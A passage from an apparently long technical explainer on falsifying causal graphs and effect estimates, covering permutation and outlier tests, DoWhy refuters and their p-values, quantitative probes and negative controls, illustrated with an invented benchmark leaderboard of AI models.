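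If p is at most 5 per cent, the original graph fits the data better than nearly all of its shuffled versions. Errors in the independence tests also affect the shuffled graphs, so a high number of failures is not enough by itself to reject the original.

Shuffling is a fairer comparison than drawing new graphs at random, because a shuffled graph implies as many independences as the original, with the same numbers of conditioning variables. A random graph with more arrows would imply fewer independences and so have fewer chances to fail. A random graph whose tests condition on fewer variables could also do better just because such tests tend to make fewer false rejections.

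A fourth variable makes the invented leaderboard large enough for an example. Let N be 1 if a model has a novel architecture, and suppose that novelty raises the score and has nothing to do with budget. The true graph is F ← B → Y ← N, and it implies five independences if we count each statement once:

- F and Y given B
- F and Y given B and N
- F and N given B
- F and N
- B and N

There are 24 ways to assign four names to the four positions in the graph. If the independence tests make no mistakes, the failures are as follows.

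| Failed independences | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arrangements | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 4 |

Only the true graph has no failures, so its p-value is 1/24, or 4.2 per cent, and it survives at the 5 per cent level. It would survive even if one of its tests failed by chance, because every other arrangement has at least two failures. A researcher who confuses the roles of budget and filtering might propose B ← F → Y ← N. This graph has two failures, because budget still predicts the score among models with the same filtering, whether or not she also conditions on novelty. Four of the 24 arrangements do at least as well, so the p-value is 17 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent level, and the test rejects her graph.

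### Graphs that the permutation test cannot judge

Some graphs could not get a small p-value on any data. Eulig and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of shuffled graphs that imply the same independences as the original, which depends only on the graph. In the four-variable example the share is 1/24, because no other arrangement is observationally equivalent to the true graph. In the original leaderboard graph, F ← B → Y, two of the six arrangements have budget (B) in the middle, so the share is 33 per cent. Even with perfect tests, a third of the shuffled versions would do as well as the correct graph.

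The two numbers lead to three possible verdicts at the 5 per cent level:

- If the companion quantity is above 5 per cent, the test cannot falsify the graph.
- If the companion quantity is at most 5 per cent but the p-value is higher, the test falsifies the graph.
- If both are at most 5 per cent, the graph survives.

*Graph refutations*, part of the user guide for the causal analysis library DoWhy, uses the same 5 per cent rule for the comparison with random graphs.

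For small graphs, the individual tests are much more useful. A single partial correlation was enough to reject B → F → Y on the leaderboard, but the permutation test can't falsify any three-variable chain. The permutation test is meant for graphs that imply many independences, some of which are expected to fail.

Unlike the usual null hypothesis, this one holds that the graph is no better than a random assignment of names, so a small p-value supports the graph. Setting the level at 5 per cent limits the chance that a randomly labelled graph passes, but not the false rejection rate, which is the probability that the test rejects a correct graph. With too few data, the independence tests miss most real dependences, so shuffled graphs also have few failures and the correct graph may not stand out. In simulations with correct graphs, the average p-value exceeded 5 per cent only for graphs of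 ten variables with ten observations. Cancelling effects can cause the same problem even in a large sample, because they create extra independences that allow shuffled graphs to pass.

### Experts with partial knowledge

To see how wrong a graph can be before it fails, Eulig and colleagues simulated experts who knew part of the true graph. Some experts knew every arrow within a subset of the variables and placed the remaining arrows at random. Others started from the true graph but added, removed and reversed some arrows. They drew true graphs with 10, 20 or 30 variables, generated 1,000 cases from each, and shuffled each expert's graph 1,000 times.

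With complete knowledge and nonlinear relationships, the average p-value was below 0.005 in every setting. At the 1 per cent level, the experts' graphs failed on average in every setting if the experts knew the arrows among at most 60 per cent of the variables. When experts altered the true graph, their graphs failed in every setting once they made 1.5 errors per true arrow. The test was stricter on the three real data sets, where graphs failed at the 5 per cent level if the expert knew the arrows among at most 80 per cent of the variables or made at least one error for every two arrows.

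The graphs that specialists had agreed on all survived.

| Data | Variables | Arrows | Cases | Failed independences | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 11 | 19 | 853 cells | 8% | 0.031 |
| Cars | 6 | 9 | 398 car models | 50% | 0.00 |
| Cloud services | 39 | 40 | 432 twenty-minute averages | 22% | 0.00 |

The protein graph came closest to failing the permutation test, although a limit on the percentage of failures would favour it. About 3 per cent of its shuffled versions had no more failures than it did. Hardly any shuffled version of the car graph had as few failures as the original, even though half of the original's independences failed.

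This is weak support for the car graph. Unless a very large share of the independence tests are wrong, a graph with that record is probably missing some arrows or a hidden confounder. Its p-value only means that other arrangements of the same arrows do worse. Nobody knows whether the car graph is correct, but Eulig and colleagues treat all three graphs as true, so they count it as a success that their method rejected none of them.

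The researchers also applied the test to graphs from three causal discovery algorithms, which learn graphs from data. They had each algorithm learn a graph from half of the protein measurements, tested that graph on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. On average, the graphs from NOTEARS and CAM were not significantly better than random. The graphs from LiNGAM passed the test and had the fewest errors when compared with the specialists' graph. Passing is weaker evidence for a learned graph than for an expert's, because many algorithms choose their arrows to match the independences in the data. Only independences that the algorithm did not use, directly or indirectly, can provide new evidence for its graph.

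### Is better than random good enough?

A graph can beat its shuffled versions and still be badly wrong. Eulig and colleagues acknowledge that their standard may look like a low bar, but they argue that shuffling is a natural baseline and that simulated experts and discovery algorithms often fail to beat it.

Their reply shows that the test can reject bad graphs, but not that the graphs it passes are good, and their own simulations suggest they may not be. When they ran the three discovery algorithms on data from known nonlinear models, the average p-values were 0.014 for NOTEARS, 0.005 for LiNGAM and 0.031 for CAM, all below 5 per cent. Yet the learned graphs contained on average between 1.5 and 3.8 errors for every arrow in the true graph. A graph can therefore be significantly better than random and still have more errors than the true graph has arrows.

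Passing the test is especially weak evidence for a claim about one effect. In a graph with forty variables, an analyst may care only about the effect of filtering on the score. If she has overlooked a common cause of the two, her estimate could be badly biased even though most of the graph is correct and it fits the data much better than its shuffled versions. She should check whether any failed independences involve filtering and the score before she looks at the overall p-value.

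It would help to know how often the test would catch a given error, but Averin and colleagues point out that no tools exist for estimating this power for a whole graph. The individual test results depend on each other, so an analyst can't simply combine their separate powers, and most existing theory applies only to very large samples.

### Testing whether the graph is true

The null hypothesis of the outlier test by Orchard and colleagues is that the graph is true, so a small p-value is evidence against the graph. The test needs a single disturbed case and enough ordinary data to learn how each variable normally responds to its direct causes.

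For every undisturbed variable, the researchers ask how unusual its value is, given the values of its direct causes in the proposed graph. The conditional outlier score is

score = −ln P(a value at least this extreme, given the direct causes).

A one-in-two event scores 0.7 and a one-in-10,000 event scores 9.2. If the graph is correct and nothing has disturbed the variable, the probability in the formula is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The score, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it exceeds s with probability e^(−s). The scores of different variables are also independent.

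These two facts allow an exact p-value. If S is the sum of the scores of the L undisturbed variables,

p = e^(−S) × (1 + S + S²/2! + … + S^(L−1)/(L−1)!).

The outlier test and Shipley's test both use Fisher's method to combine p-values. Shipley's test uses one p-value for each missing arrow, while the outlier test uses one for each undisturbed variable.

In the example of the developer with the freak grant, the grant disturbed the budget, which leaves filtering and the benchmark result, so L = 2. Under F → B → Y, the one-in-10,000 filtering effort has a score of 9.21. The benchmark result has a score of 0.69, because half of all models with that budget would have a result at least as unusual. The sum is 9.90 and the p-value is e^(−9.90) × (1 + 9.90), or about 0.0005. Under F ← B → Y, if 40 per cent of developers with that budget would show a filtering effort at least as unusual, the effort's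 score is only 0.92. The sum falls to 1.61 and the p-value rises to 0.52.

Orchard and colleagues also offer a version that uses only the largest score. It gives the earlier p-value for F → B → Y, 1 − (1 − 0.0001)² = 0.0002. This version works best when a graph has one serious error. Suppose a graph has 19 undisturbed variables, one with a score of 6 and the others with an average score of 1. The sum is 24, which gives a p-value of 0.13, but the largest score alone gives 0.046. The sum works better when many scores are moderately high. Two further versions count the scores above a threshold or compare the whole set of scores with the exponential distribution.

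All this depends on how the researchers found the case. If they picked it because its values looked extreme and then used the same values in the test, the scores no longer follow the exponential distribution. An analyst also cannot use the data to guess which variable was disturbed and then proceed as if she had known. If she knows only that there was one disturbance, she can leave out each variable in turn and use the largest of the resulting p-values. In simulations, this reduced power only slightly.

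The main practical difficulty is estimating how each variable depends on its causes, especially when it has many. Orchard and colleagues therefore also developed marginal versions of the tests, which use only how unusual each value is overall. These rely on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. If a one-in-10 event appears to have caused a one-in-10,000 event, the score rises by 6.9, from 2.3 to 9.2. An increase of 6.9 or more typically has a probability of at most e^(−6.9), or about 0.001.

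Reversed arrows can produce such jumps because outliers tend to weaken as their effects spread. In a linear model with normal variables and a correlation of 0.7 between cause and effect, an outlier with a score of 10 typically leads to one of at most about 0.7² × 10 = 4.9. If the graph reverses the arrow, the weaker outlier seems to have caused the stronger one.

### A cloud graph that beats chance and still fails

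Orchard and colleagues ran both kinds of test on PetShop, a data set from a cloud application made up of many small services. Engineers often have a map of which service calls which, and they reverse its arrows to get a causal graph of delays, since a slow service delays the services that call it. PetShop covers 18 abnormal events and three traffic scenarios. For comparison, the researchers used light measurements from Causal Chambers, a collection of data from physical devices whose causal structure is well understood.

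| | PetShop service graph | Causal Chambers graph |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | Better than random in every scenario | Better than random |
| Outlier tests, marginal versions | Rejected more often than the chosen level allows, and for almost every event in heavy traffic | Rejected no more often than the chosen level |
| Outlier tests, conditional versions | Rejected even more often | Rejected slightly more often than the chosen level |

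The PetShop results are compatible, because a graph can contain a lot of correct information and still be wrong in places. For example, the service map might leave out shared hardware, which can slow several services at once. An engineer who wants a rough guide to where delays spread might accept the graph, but one who wants to predict the exact effect of a repair should not.

The rejections could also have other causes. The marginal tests are valid only if the true graph is a polytree, meaning that at most one path connects any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A polytree with 39 variables has at most 38 arrows, so the cloud graph that Eulig and colleagues tested, which has 40, is not a polytree. Other service graphs may well have the same problem. The conditional tests do not need this assumption, and they rejected the PetShop graph even more often. But they also rejected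 the Causal Chambers graph slightly too often, perhaps because of errors in the estimated conditional scores. These errors probably inflate the PetShop figures too, but they would have to be much larger to explain a rejection for almost every event.

One way to test a proposed graph is to learn a graph from the data and reject the proposal if the two are not observationally equivalent. A single mistake in the learned graph is then enough to reject a correct proposal. When Orchard and colleagues tried this with a discovery algorithm called GRaSP, the test rejected the graphs for PetShop and Causal Chambers every time, and in simulations it rejected nearly all graphs, including the true ones.

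### Testing the equations or the algorithm

A low p-value can also count against a whole family of models. Schkoda and Drton (2023), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for linear non-Gaussian structural equation models*, test the null hypothesis that some linear causal model fits the data, whatever its arrows. In a linear model without hidden variables, every measured variable is a weighted sum of the same independent noise terms, and there are as many noise terms as variables. This restricts the averages of products of two or three variables. With two variables X and Y, measured as deviations from their means, the restriction concerns this table:

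| | | |
|---|---|---|
| E[X²] | E[XY] | E[Y²] |
| E[X³] | E[X²Y] | E[XY²] |
| E[X²Y] | E[XY²] | E[Y³] |

Each noise term contributes multiples of one fixed row to the table. With only two noise terms, the table's three rows cannot be linearly independent, so the determinant must be zero. The test checks whether the estimated table's determinant differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Larger tables extend the test to more variables and to models with hidden confounders.

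Schkoda and Drton applied the test to ecological data on plant diversity and productivity, which other researchers had analysed with a linear model. The p-value was 0.003 without hidden variables and 0.013 with one hidden confounder, so a linear model fits poorly in either case. A result like this is a reason to doubt any effect estimated from linear equations, even if the graph's arrows are correct. A high p-value would not have supported any particular graph, because the null hypothesis includes all graphs.

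Other checks test the algorithm that learned the graph. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) runs an algorithm on different subsets of the variables and looks for contradictions. For example, an algorithm might conclude that budget affects score when it's given budget, score and architecture, but that score affects budget when it's given interest rates instead of architecture. This could happen if interest rates affected score both directly and through budget, and the two effects cancelled. Rates and score would then be independent, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness would conclude that budget is a collider between them. Cross-validation would not reveal the mistake, because rates and score are independent in the whole population.

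Faller and colleagues built an incompatibility score from such contradictions and tested it on 100 simulated data sets that met the assumptions of their chosen algorithm. Contradictions were common even on these data sets. Runs with more contradictions tended to produce graphs with more errors, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the number of arrows in the true graph. When the researchers used the score to choose between two settings of the algorithm, they got the more accurate graph for 68 per cent of the data sets and the less accurate one for 28 per cent.

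That makes the score useful for choosing between settings, but not for rejecting a particular graph. An algorithm may find the true graph when run on all the variables and still return incompatible graphs on some of the subsets. It can also avoid contradictions by always returning an uninformative graph, such as one with every possible arrow and a hidden confounder for every pair. Faller and colleagues give no threshold for an acceptable score.

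In *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025) test predictions about two variables that did not appear together in the data used for learning. Suppose one table from the leaderboard lists budgets and filtering, and another lists budgets and scores. Under F ← B → Y, the two tables together predict the 12-point gap between filtered and unfiltered models, while F → B ← Y predicts no gap. A third table with filtering and scores would show the gap and so refute F → B ← Y, but it would not refute F → B → Y, which also predicts 12 points.

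## Altering the data to challenge an effect estimate

After a graph passes its independence tests, an analyst still needs to check the effect estimate, such as the 12 points that filtering seems to add on the invented leaderboard. She can use a refuter, a check that alters the data in a way that has a known consequence and repeats the same analysis. For example, if she replaces the record of who filtered with coin flips, the estimated effect should drop to zero. If it doesn't, something in the analysis is wrong. The DoWhy library made refuters popular by letting analysts run each one with about one line of code.

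Suppose the leaderboard leaves out the budgets. The analyst can then only compare filtered with unfiltered models, so she estimates an effect of 12 points, although the true effect is 0.

### Replacing the treatment or the outcome

The placebo treatment refuter replaces the treatment column with random values or shuffles the existing values between rows. *dowhy.causal_refuters package*, documentation from DoWhy's maintainers at PyWhy, gives a default of 100 repetitions. On the leaderboard, shuffling spreads rich and poor developers evenly across the two groups, so both groups average about 50 points and usually differ by no more than 1.8 points.

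Shuffling the treatments is a good way to find mistakes in code. Suppose the analyst's script subtracts a stored value of 44, left over from an earlier run, instead of computing the average of the unfiltered models. The original estimate is still 56 − 44 = 12, so nothing looks wrong. With shuffled treatments, the script returns 50 − 44 = 6 when the estimate should be close to 0.

Shuffling can also expose leakage, where information about the outcome affects choices that the analyst should have made without it. Suppose a script tries 20 unrelated definitions of "filtered" and reports the one with the largest gap. If she shuffles all 20 columns and reruns the whole script, the reported gap will still average about 1.7 points, because the largest of 20 chance differences is nearly always positive. If she shuffles only the winning definition and doesn't rerun the selection step, the gap will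 average zero and the test will miss the leakage.

The dummy outcome refuter keeps the treatment and replaces the outcome with random noise. The estimated effect should again be zero. In a more demanding version, DoWhy fits a model to predict the outcome from the measured confounders and uses the predictions as the new outcome. The treatment has no effect on this outcome but the confounders do, so an analysis that adjusts for them badly will estimate a nonzero effect.

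A simulated outcome includes an effect of known size. If the leaderboard did record budgets, the analyst could generate scores from 40 + 20B + 5F plus noise and check that her analysis returns 5. If she had forgotten to adjust for budget, it would return 17. The test can therefore detect an omitted confounder, but only one that she recorded and included in the simulation. It can also detect an estimator that is wrong for the shape of the data, such as a straight line fitted to a curve.

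The result carries over only if the simulation resembles the real data, and Sharma and colleagues warn that different simulations may rank the same estimators differently. The title of *A Plasmode Benchmark Can Refute but Cannot Certify* (2026) states the limit of such tests. A plasmode benchmark attaches simulated outcomes to real records. An estimator that fails on it has a real defect, but one that succeeds has only been shown to work in the simulated world.

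Shuffling the treatment and shuffling the outcome can give different results, and the difference may help locate a fault. In *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, Rehill and Biddle (2023) used a causal forest to estimate the effect of extra schooling on incomes in Australia. This method trains one model to predict the treatment and another to predict the outcome, then works with what they fail to predict. Shuffling the treatment gave an effect of $9, with a standard error of $256. Shuffling the outcome gave −$716, with a standard error of $535. Rehill and Biddle concluded that the outcome model was working well and the treatment model less so. The evidence for a fault is weak, since chance alone would produce a value at least as far from zero as −$716 about 18 per cent of the time.

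### Adding a variable, dropping rows and blurring the confounders

The remaining refuters make changes that should barely affect the estimate. The random common cause refuter adds a column of random numbers and adjusts for it as if it were a confounder. Despite the refuter's name, this column causes nothing and is unrelated to the treatment or the outcome. On the leaderboard, adding it typically moves the 12-point estimate by a few hundredths of a point. A much larger shift would suggest that the estimator is overfitting or has too little data for the number of variables it adjusts for.

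The data subset refuter repeats the analysis on a random part of the data, 80 per cent by default. With 800 of the 1,000 models, the estimate usually stays between 11.2 and 12.8. If it varied much more, a few unusual models might account for the result.

The bootstrap refuter draws a new data set of the original size from the existing rows, so some rows appear several times and others not at all. DoWhy's current version also adds noise to the measured confounders to imitate measurement error, which makes the test much harsher. Suppose the leaderboard records budgets and the analyst correctly adjusts for them, which gives an effect of 0. With the default settings, the refuter flips a yes-or-no confounder in about 10 per cent of rows. Among the models now labelled as having large budgets, 97 per cent of the filtered ones actually have them, compared with only 69 per cent of the unfiltered ones.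 The adjustment therefore no longer removes all of the confounding, and the estimate rises to 5.6 points. The analyst would be wrong to discard her correct estimate because of this, but she has learned that it depends on accurate budget records.

Sharma and colleagues classify these checks using two terms from software testing. Placebo treatments and dummy outcomes are "integration" tests, which run the whole analysis, so a failure can come from a mistake at any step and does not show which one. Subsets and bootstrap samples are "unit" tests, which examine only the estimation step.

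A failed unit test can be ambiguous too. In one simulation by Sharma and colleagues, the analyst adjusts for an instrument, a variable like the voucher for data filtering, and the estimate varies widely between bootstrap samples. The right remedy is to stop adjusting for the instrument, but she might instead collect more data or use a better estimator. She cannot tell from the data which remedy is right, because a poor estimator applied to the right variables could produce the same instability.

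### Why the p-values are nearly always large

DoWhy reports a p-value with each refuter. It computes

p = 2 × min(share of new estimates above the reference, share below it),

where the reference is the value the analysis ought to return. For a placebo treatment the reference is zero, and for a random common cause, a subset or a bootstrap sample it is the original estimate. If 47 of 100 placebo estimates are above zero and 53 below, p is 0.94.

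These p-values are close to 1 when the analysis works as it should, because the new estimates centre on the reference and about half fall on each side. In an ordinary test, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is correct. Here, a p-value below 0.05 requires that no more than two estimates out of 100 fall on one side. This makes the false rejection rate practically zero instead of 5 per cent, but it also greatly reduces the test's power. An estimator whose placebo results are off by one and a half times their own standard deviation still gets a p-value of about 0.13.

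The p-value is even less useful for judging stability. An erratic estimator produces subset estimates that vary widely but still tend to center on the original estimate, so p stays high. The spread of the subset estimates is a better measure of stability.

Some researchers use the same shuffles to calculate a different p-value, for which a small value is the desired result. *Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025), a study of home energy improvements, shuffled the treatment 1,600 times and tested the null hypothesis that the real estimate is no different from the placebo estimates. On the leaderboard, the 12-point estimate lies more than 13 standard deviations from the centre of the placebo estimates, so this p-value would be practically zero. That would show that filtering and scores are associated, which was not in doubt, but the p-value would be just as small if something other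 than filtering caused the difference.

### A confounded estimate that passes every test

The table shows the refuters' average results for two analyses of the leaderboard. One lacks the budgets and its estimate is wrong, while the other adjusts for the budgets and its estimate is right.

| Alteration | Correct response | Budgets missing | Budgets adjusted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 12 | 0 |
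| Shuffled treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated outcome with an effect of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Random common cause | No change | 12 | 0 |
| 80 per cent subset | No change | 12 | 0 |
| Bootstrap with noisy confounders | No change | 12 | 5.6 |

The wrong estimate passes every test, but the correct one fails the bootstrap test. That test adds noise to the confounder, which can harm only an analysis that adjusts for it.

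It is easy to see why the placebo treatment misses the problem. Confounding requires an arrow from budget to filtering. Shuffling the treatment removes that arrow together with any arrow from filtering to the score. For a shuffled treatment F* and any set of measured variables X,

E[Y | F* = 1, X] − E[Y | F* = 0, X] = E[Y | X] − E[Y | X] = 0.

The equation holds no matter how strongly budget affected the original choice to filter. A random outcome is also unrelated to budget. The random common cause W is independent of everything else, so E[Y | F, W] = E[Y | F], and adjusting for W leaves the estimate at 12 points. A random subset has the same proportions of rich and poor developers as the full leaderboard, so it reproduces the bias.

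A more general argument applies to any refuter that uses only the recorded data. Without its budgets, the invented leaderboard is observationally equivalent to a second world with no hidden confounder, in which filtering really does add 12 points. A refuter receives the same two columns from either world, so even if it adds random numbers, it must reject the estimate equally often in both. In the second world the estimate is correct, so every rejection is false. The refuter's power against the hidden confounder therefore equals its false rejection rate. Only information from outside the two columns can improve on this. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) likewise states that no direct test for hidden confounders exists.

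In *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026), the estimated effect lay far outside the results of 600 shuffles, and the study concluded that neither chance nor a "model artefact" could explain it. But a different check in the same study found an association between blood glucose and smoking that its graph did not account for, which it attributed to hidden shared causes. The shuffles ruled out chance but not such causes. *CauSec* (2026), which compares tools that scan software for security flaws, found its effects generally stable under refuters like those described here, but a simulated hidden confounder reversed the sign of the effect for two of the four tools.

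These tests can also miss a mistake about the role of a measured variable. In the simulation where adjusting for a mediator turned a true effect of 10 into a precise estimate of zero, the analyst measured every variable but mistook the mediator for a confounder. Shuffling the treatment gives an estimate of zero, as it should. Adding a random common cause or using a subset of the data leaves the estimate at zero. If she simulates an outcome from the supposed confounder and adds a treatment effect of 5, her analysis returns 5. Sharma and colleagues suggest comparing the estimates from two graphs, one that treats the variable as a confounder and one that treats it as a mediator. The gap between 0 and 10 would show her how much the estimate depends on that choice, but not which graph is right.

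A treatment may also be the beginning of the outcome. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three refuters to each of five estimated effects. The estimates passed all 15 tests, with placebo effects within 0.002 of zero and the other estimates moving by less than 0.01. In the largest estimated effect, a change from staying centred to moving right raised the probability of a lane change by 0.498, but a car that is moving right may already be changing lanes. When the researchers used only data from before any sideways movement began, the estimated effects of sideways speed and acceleration fell from around 0.4–0.6 to 0.07–0.09. None of the refuters could have shown this dependence on the time window.

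### The library's own demonstration

PyWhy's *Applying refutation tests to the Lalonde and IHDP datasets* runs three refuters on two well-known data sets. The LaLonde data cover 445 people in a randomised trial of an American job-training programme, and the outcome is their 1978 earnings. The IHDP data combine 25 background variables from a programme for premature babies with simulated outcomes. Both analyses use propensity score weighting, which estimates each person's probability of treatment from the background variables and gives more weight to people whose actual treatment was unlikely.

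| | LaLonde | IHDP |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $1,640 | 4.03 |
| Shuffled treatment | −$127 (p = 0.78) | −0.44 (p = 0.10) |
| Random common cause | $1,640 (p = 1.00) | 4.03 (p = 1.00) |
| Random subset | $1,610 (p = 0.96) | 4.03 (p = 0.90) |

Both estimates pass by the usual 5 per cent rule, but the placebo result for IHDP is worth investigating. With 100 shuffles, a p-value of 0.10 means that only about five of the placebo estimates lay on one side of zero. If the estimator were unbiased for a shuffled treatment, about 50 would. This imbalance is very unlikely to be chance, and it suggests that the estimator is off by roughly a tenth of the estimated effect when the treatment does nothing.

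The random common cause results are suspicious for the opposite reason, because the new estimates match the originals to about 14 digits. A random column always correlates slightly with the treatment and the outcome by chance, so adjusting for it should move the LaLonde estimate by something like $20 in a single repetition. Averaging over many repetitions would shrink the change but not remove it. The software probably reused the old propensity scores without including the added column. If so, the test was never run, and the p-value of 1.00 is not evidence for the estimate.

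The choice of data also limits what the demonstration can show. Random assignment had already removed most of the confounding from the LaLonde data, and the IHDP outcomes were simulated from the measured background variables. Both estimates were therefore likely to be about right, so the fact that they passed does not show whether the refuters would reject a bad estimate. The IHDP file allowed a far stronger check, because it lists each child's expected outcome both with and without the programme. The average of the differences is the true effect, but the demonstration does not compare it with the estimate.

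No published simulation study appears to measure how often each refuter catches each kind of mistake. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by planting coding errors, leaks, unstable estimators and omitted variables in simulated analyses and counting the rejections. The argument about the two worlds already answers the question for hidden confounders, but for the other mistakes users have little more than examples to rely on.

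### What users read into a pass

In *Introduction to Causal Inference*, a tutorial on the LaLonde data, Mendez counts the estimate's survival of the refuters as part of "strong evidence that the training effect is real". The placebo effect was $62, against an original estimate of $1,676, and the three p-values were 0.92, 0.90 and 0.80. Those values are ordinary for any analysis that runs correctly. The training effect is probably real, but the reason to believe so is that the programme assigned people to training at random. In the accompanying slides, *Causal Inference with DoWhy*, Mendez says more accurately that refutation "can falsify, never confirm".

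Researchers make the same mistake with real observational data. In their study of prompts and generated code, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues found placebo effects of almost zero and concluded "that the estimation is valid". But a working script would give that result with or without confounding. They also added a random common cause to judge sensitivity to unobserved confounding. This test cannot measure that sensitivity because the added variable is unrelated to every other variable.

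PyWhy's documentation encourages this second misreading by describing the random common cause as a confounder "that may have been unobserved", although a column of independent random numbers does not confound anything. A 2026 University of Edinburgh lecture lists an independently drawn "unobserved" common cause, then illustrates it with a variable that shifts both treatment and outcome by a chosen amount. These are separate procedures. Adding pure noise should hardly change the estimate, but adding a variable that affects both treatment and outcome can change it substantially, and the analyst then has to judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

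Sharma and colleagues never offered the refuters as verification, and the Edinburgh lecture describes them as quick sanity checks. They take minutes to run, and the script with the stored 44 shows that a serious mistake can still produce a plausible number. Analysts have no better excuse for skipping them than programmers have for shipping untested software. But a pass is mainly evidence about the code and the estimator, so a paper should not present it as evidence about the world. A pass should not make a reader less worried about a confounder.

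### Checking effects whose size is already known

In *Quantitative probing*, Grünbaum, Stern and Lang (2023) suspect that generic refuters are too weak to separate a correct model from a plausible but wrong one. They propose instead that, before the analysis, an expert list some effects other than the target effect whose sizes, or at least signs, are already known. The model then has to predict these effects, called probes, along with the target effect, and a wrong prediction for any probe counts against the whole analysis.

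Suppose controlled experiments have shown that doubling the training text adds 3 points to a benchmark score, but an analysis of leaderboard data that doesn't include developers' budgets puts the effect at 9 points. The analyst then has a reason to distrust the estimate for filtering as well, since rich developers can afford both more text and filtering. The amount of training text serves here as a probe, a variable whose effect is already known, and a probe whose known effect is zero is called a negative control.

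Grünbaum and colleagues illustrate the method with 10,000 simulated observations of a garden. They want the effect of a sprinkler on how slippery the lawn is. As probes, they use two effects they expect to be positive, that of the sprinkler on the lawn's wetness and that of wetness on slipperiness. With the correct graph, the target effect is 0.52 and the probes are 0.62 and 0.81. With some arrows reversed, the target effect is 0. The second probe is still 0.81, but the first is also 0, which exposes the mistake.

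They then measured how well this works on random graphs of seven variables. A discovery algorithm received 1,000 cases and 30 per cent of the true arrows (rounded down), and 24 known effects served as probes. A probe succeeded if the estimate was within 0.1 of the truth. Of 2,200 runs, 814 stopped because of modelling problems that would have needed manual repair. In the other 1,386, the average error in the estimated target effect fell as the share of successful probes rose. Nearly all runs got at least 80 per cent of their probes right, partly because many of the true effects were zero and easy to reproduce, so a high score was less impressive than it sounds.

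In 15 runs, every probe succeeded but the estimate of the target effect was still off by 0.2 or more. Some of these graphs had two unconnected parts, with the useful probes in one and the target in the other. Four such failures remained among the 656 runs with connected graphs. In one, a probe had a true effect of 0.07 and the model estimated it as 0, which was within the 0.1 tolerance. In another, the probes did not include the effect that would have exposed the error.

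The algorithm could see all seven variables, so the simulation did not measure how well probes detect hidden confounders. In principle they can, because an expert's knowledge of an effect adds information that the data lack, but only if the hidden variable biases the estimate for a probe as well as the estimate for the target. If large budgets raise scores but don't affect how much text developers use, the estimate for the probe, training text, will be correct at 3 points, while the estimate for the target, filtering, will still be wrong by 12 points.

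## Using extra data to detect hidden confounding

A negative control requires less expert knowledge than other probes, because the analyst only needs to know that an effect is zero. Suppose the leaderboard still omits the budgets but also lists each model's score W for transcribing speech. Developers train this skill on audio recordings, which their text filters never touch, so the analyst assumes that filtering cannot affect W. Large budgets pay for more recordings, and the true equation is

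W = 30 + 10B + noise.

Filtered models average 30 + 10 × 0.8 = 38 points on this task, and unfiltered ones average 30 + 10 × 0.2 = 32. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7, so chance cannot plausibly explain the 6-point lead. If filtering did not produce the lead either, the two groups must differ in some other way, and the analyst has good reason to distrust the 12 points that filtering seems to add to the benchmark score.

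### Two kinds of negative control

W is a negative control outcome. *Identifiability and partial identification under spatial confounding in additive risk models* (2026), a paper on health risks that vary between neighbourhoods, gives two conditions for a valid one: the exposure must not affect it, and the hidden confounding that affects the main outcome must also affect it. For a linear model, *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) writes the bias as the confounder's effect on the outcome multiplied by a term for how strongly the confounder is associated with the treatment. On the leaderboard, the share of large budgets is 0.6 higher among filtered models, so the confounding that produces the 12-point bias in the benchmark also produces a bias of 10 × 0.6 = 6 points in transcription.

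A negative control treatment is a variable that cannot affect the outcome but shares hidden causes with the real treatment. For example, some developers announce their models with an expensive film. The film cannot raise a model's benchmark score, but suppose developers make one with probability 0.6 if they have a large budget and 0.2 if they have a small one. Among unfiltered models, those with a film then average 48.6 points and those without one average 42.2. This difference again suggests a hidden common cause.

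Restricting the test to unfiltered models matters if filtering raises scores, because developers who make films also tend to filter. Across all models, films would then predict scores even if budgets affected the benchmark only through filtering. *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* (2025) describes this restriction to untreated cases and its limitation, which is that the test can only show whether the treated and untreated groups would have differed without treatment, not whether they would have differed with it.

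Unlike a shuffled treatment, a real negative control keeps the developers' original choices, so it can still reveal the confounding. It can also distinguish the wrong analysis from the right one, because the gap in W disappears if the analyst obtains the budgets and adjusts for them. Filtered and unfiltered models both average 40 with large budgets and 30 with small ones.

The extra column alone would not have been enough, because filtering could actually add 12 points to one score and 6 to the other. The analyst can rule this out only because she knows something about text filters and audio recordings.

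### Imperfect controls

That knowledge may be wrong. Cleaner text might improve a model's spelling and therefore its transcripts, in which case part of the 6-point gap would be a real effect of filtering. Filtering and W might also share a cause that has nothing to do with the benchmark. For example, a company that sells voice assistants might collect more recordings and also employ engineers who insist on filtering. W would then reveal a confounder that doesn't bias the estimate the analyst cares about.

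Even a valid control does not show how large the bias in the main estimate is. The simplest correction assumes that both comparisons suffer from the same bias and subtracts one gap from the other. On the leaderboard this gives 12 − 6 = 6 points, which is still wrong because budget affects the benchmark twice as strongly as it affects transcription. Rohde and Hazlett (2024), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, replace this assumption with two numbers that the analyst has to defend. In their approach,

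corrected effect = 12 − m × (6 − d),

where m is the bias in the benchmark comparison divided by the bias in the transcription comparison, and d is the real effect of filtering on transcription. The true values are m = 2 and d = 0, and they give the correct answer of 0. An analyst who could only say that m lies between 1 and 3 would get a range from −6 to 6 points. If she also allowed filtering to add up to 1 point to transcription, the range would extend from −6 to 7.

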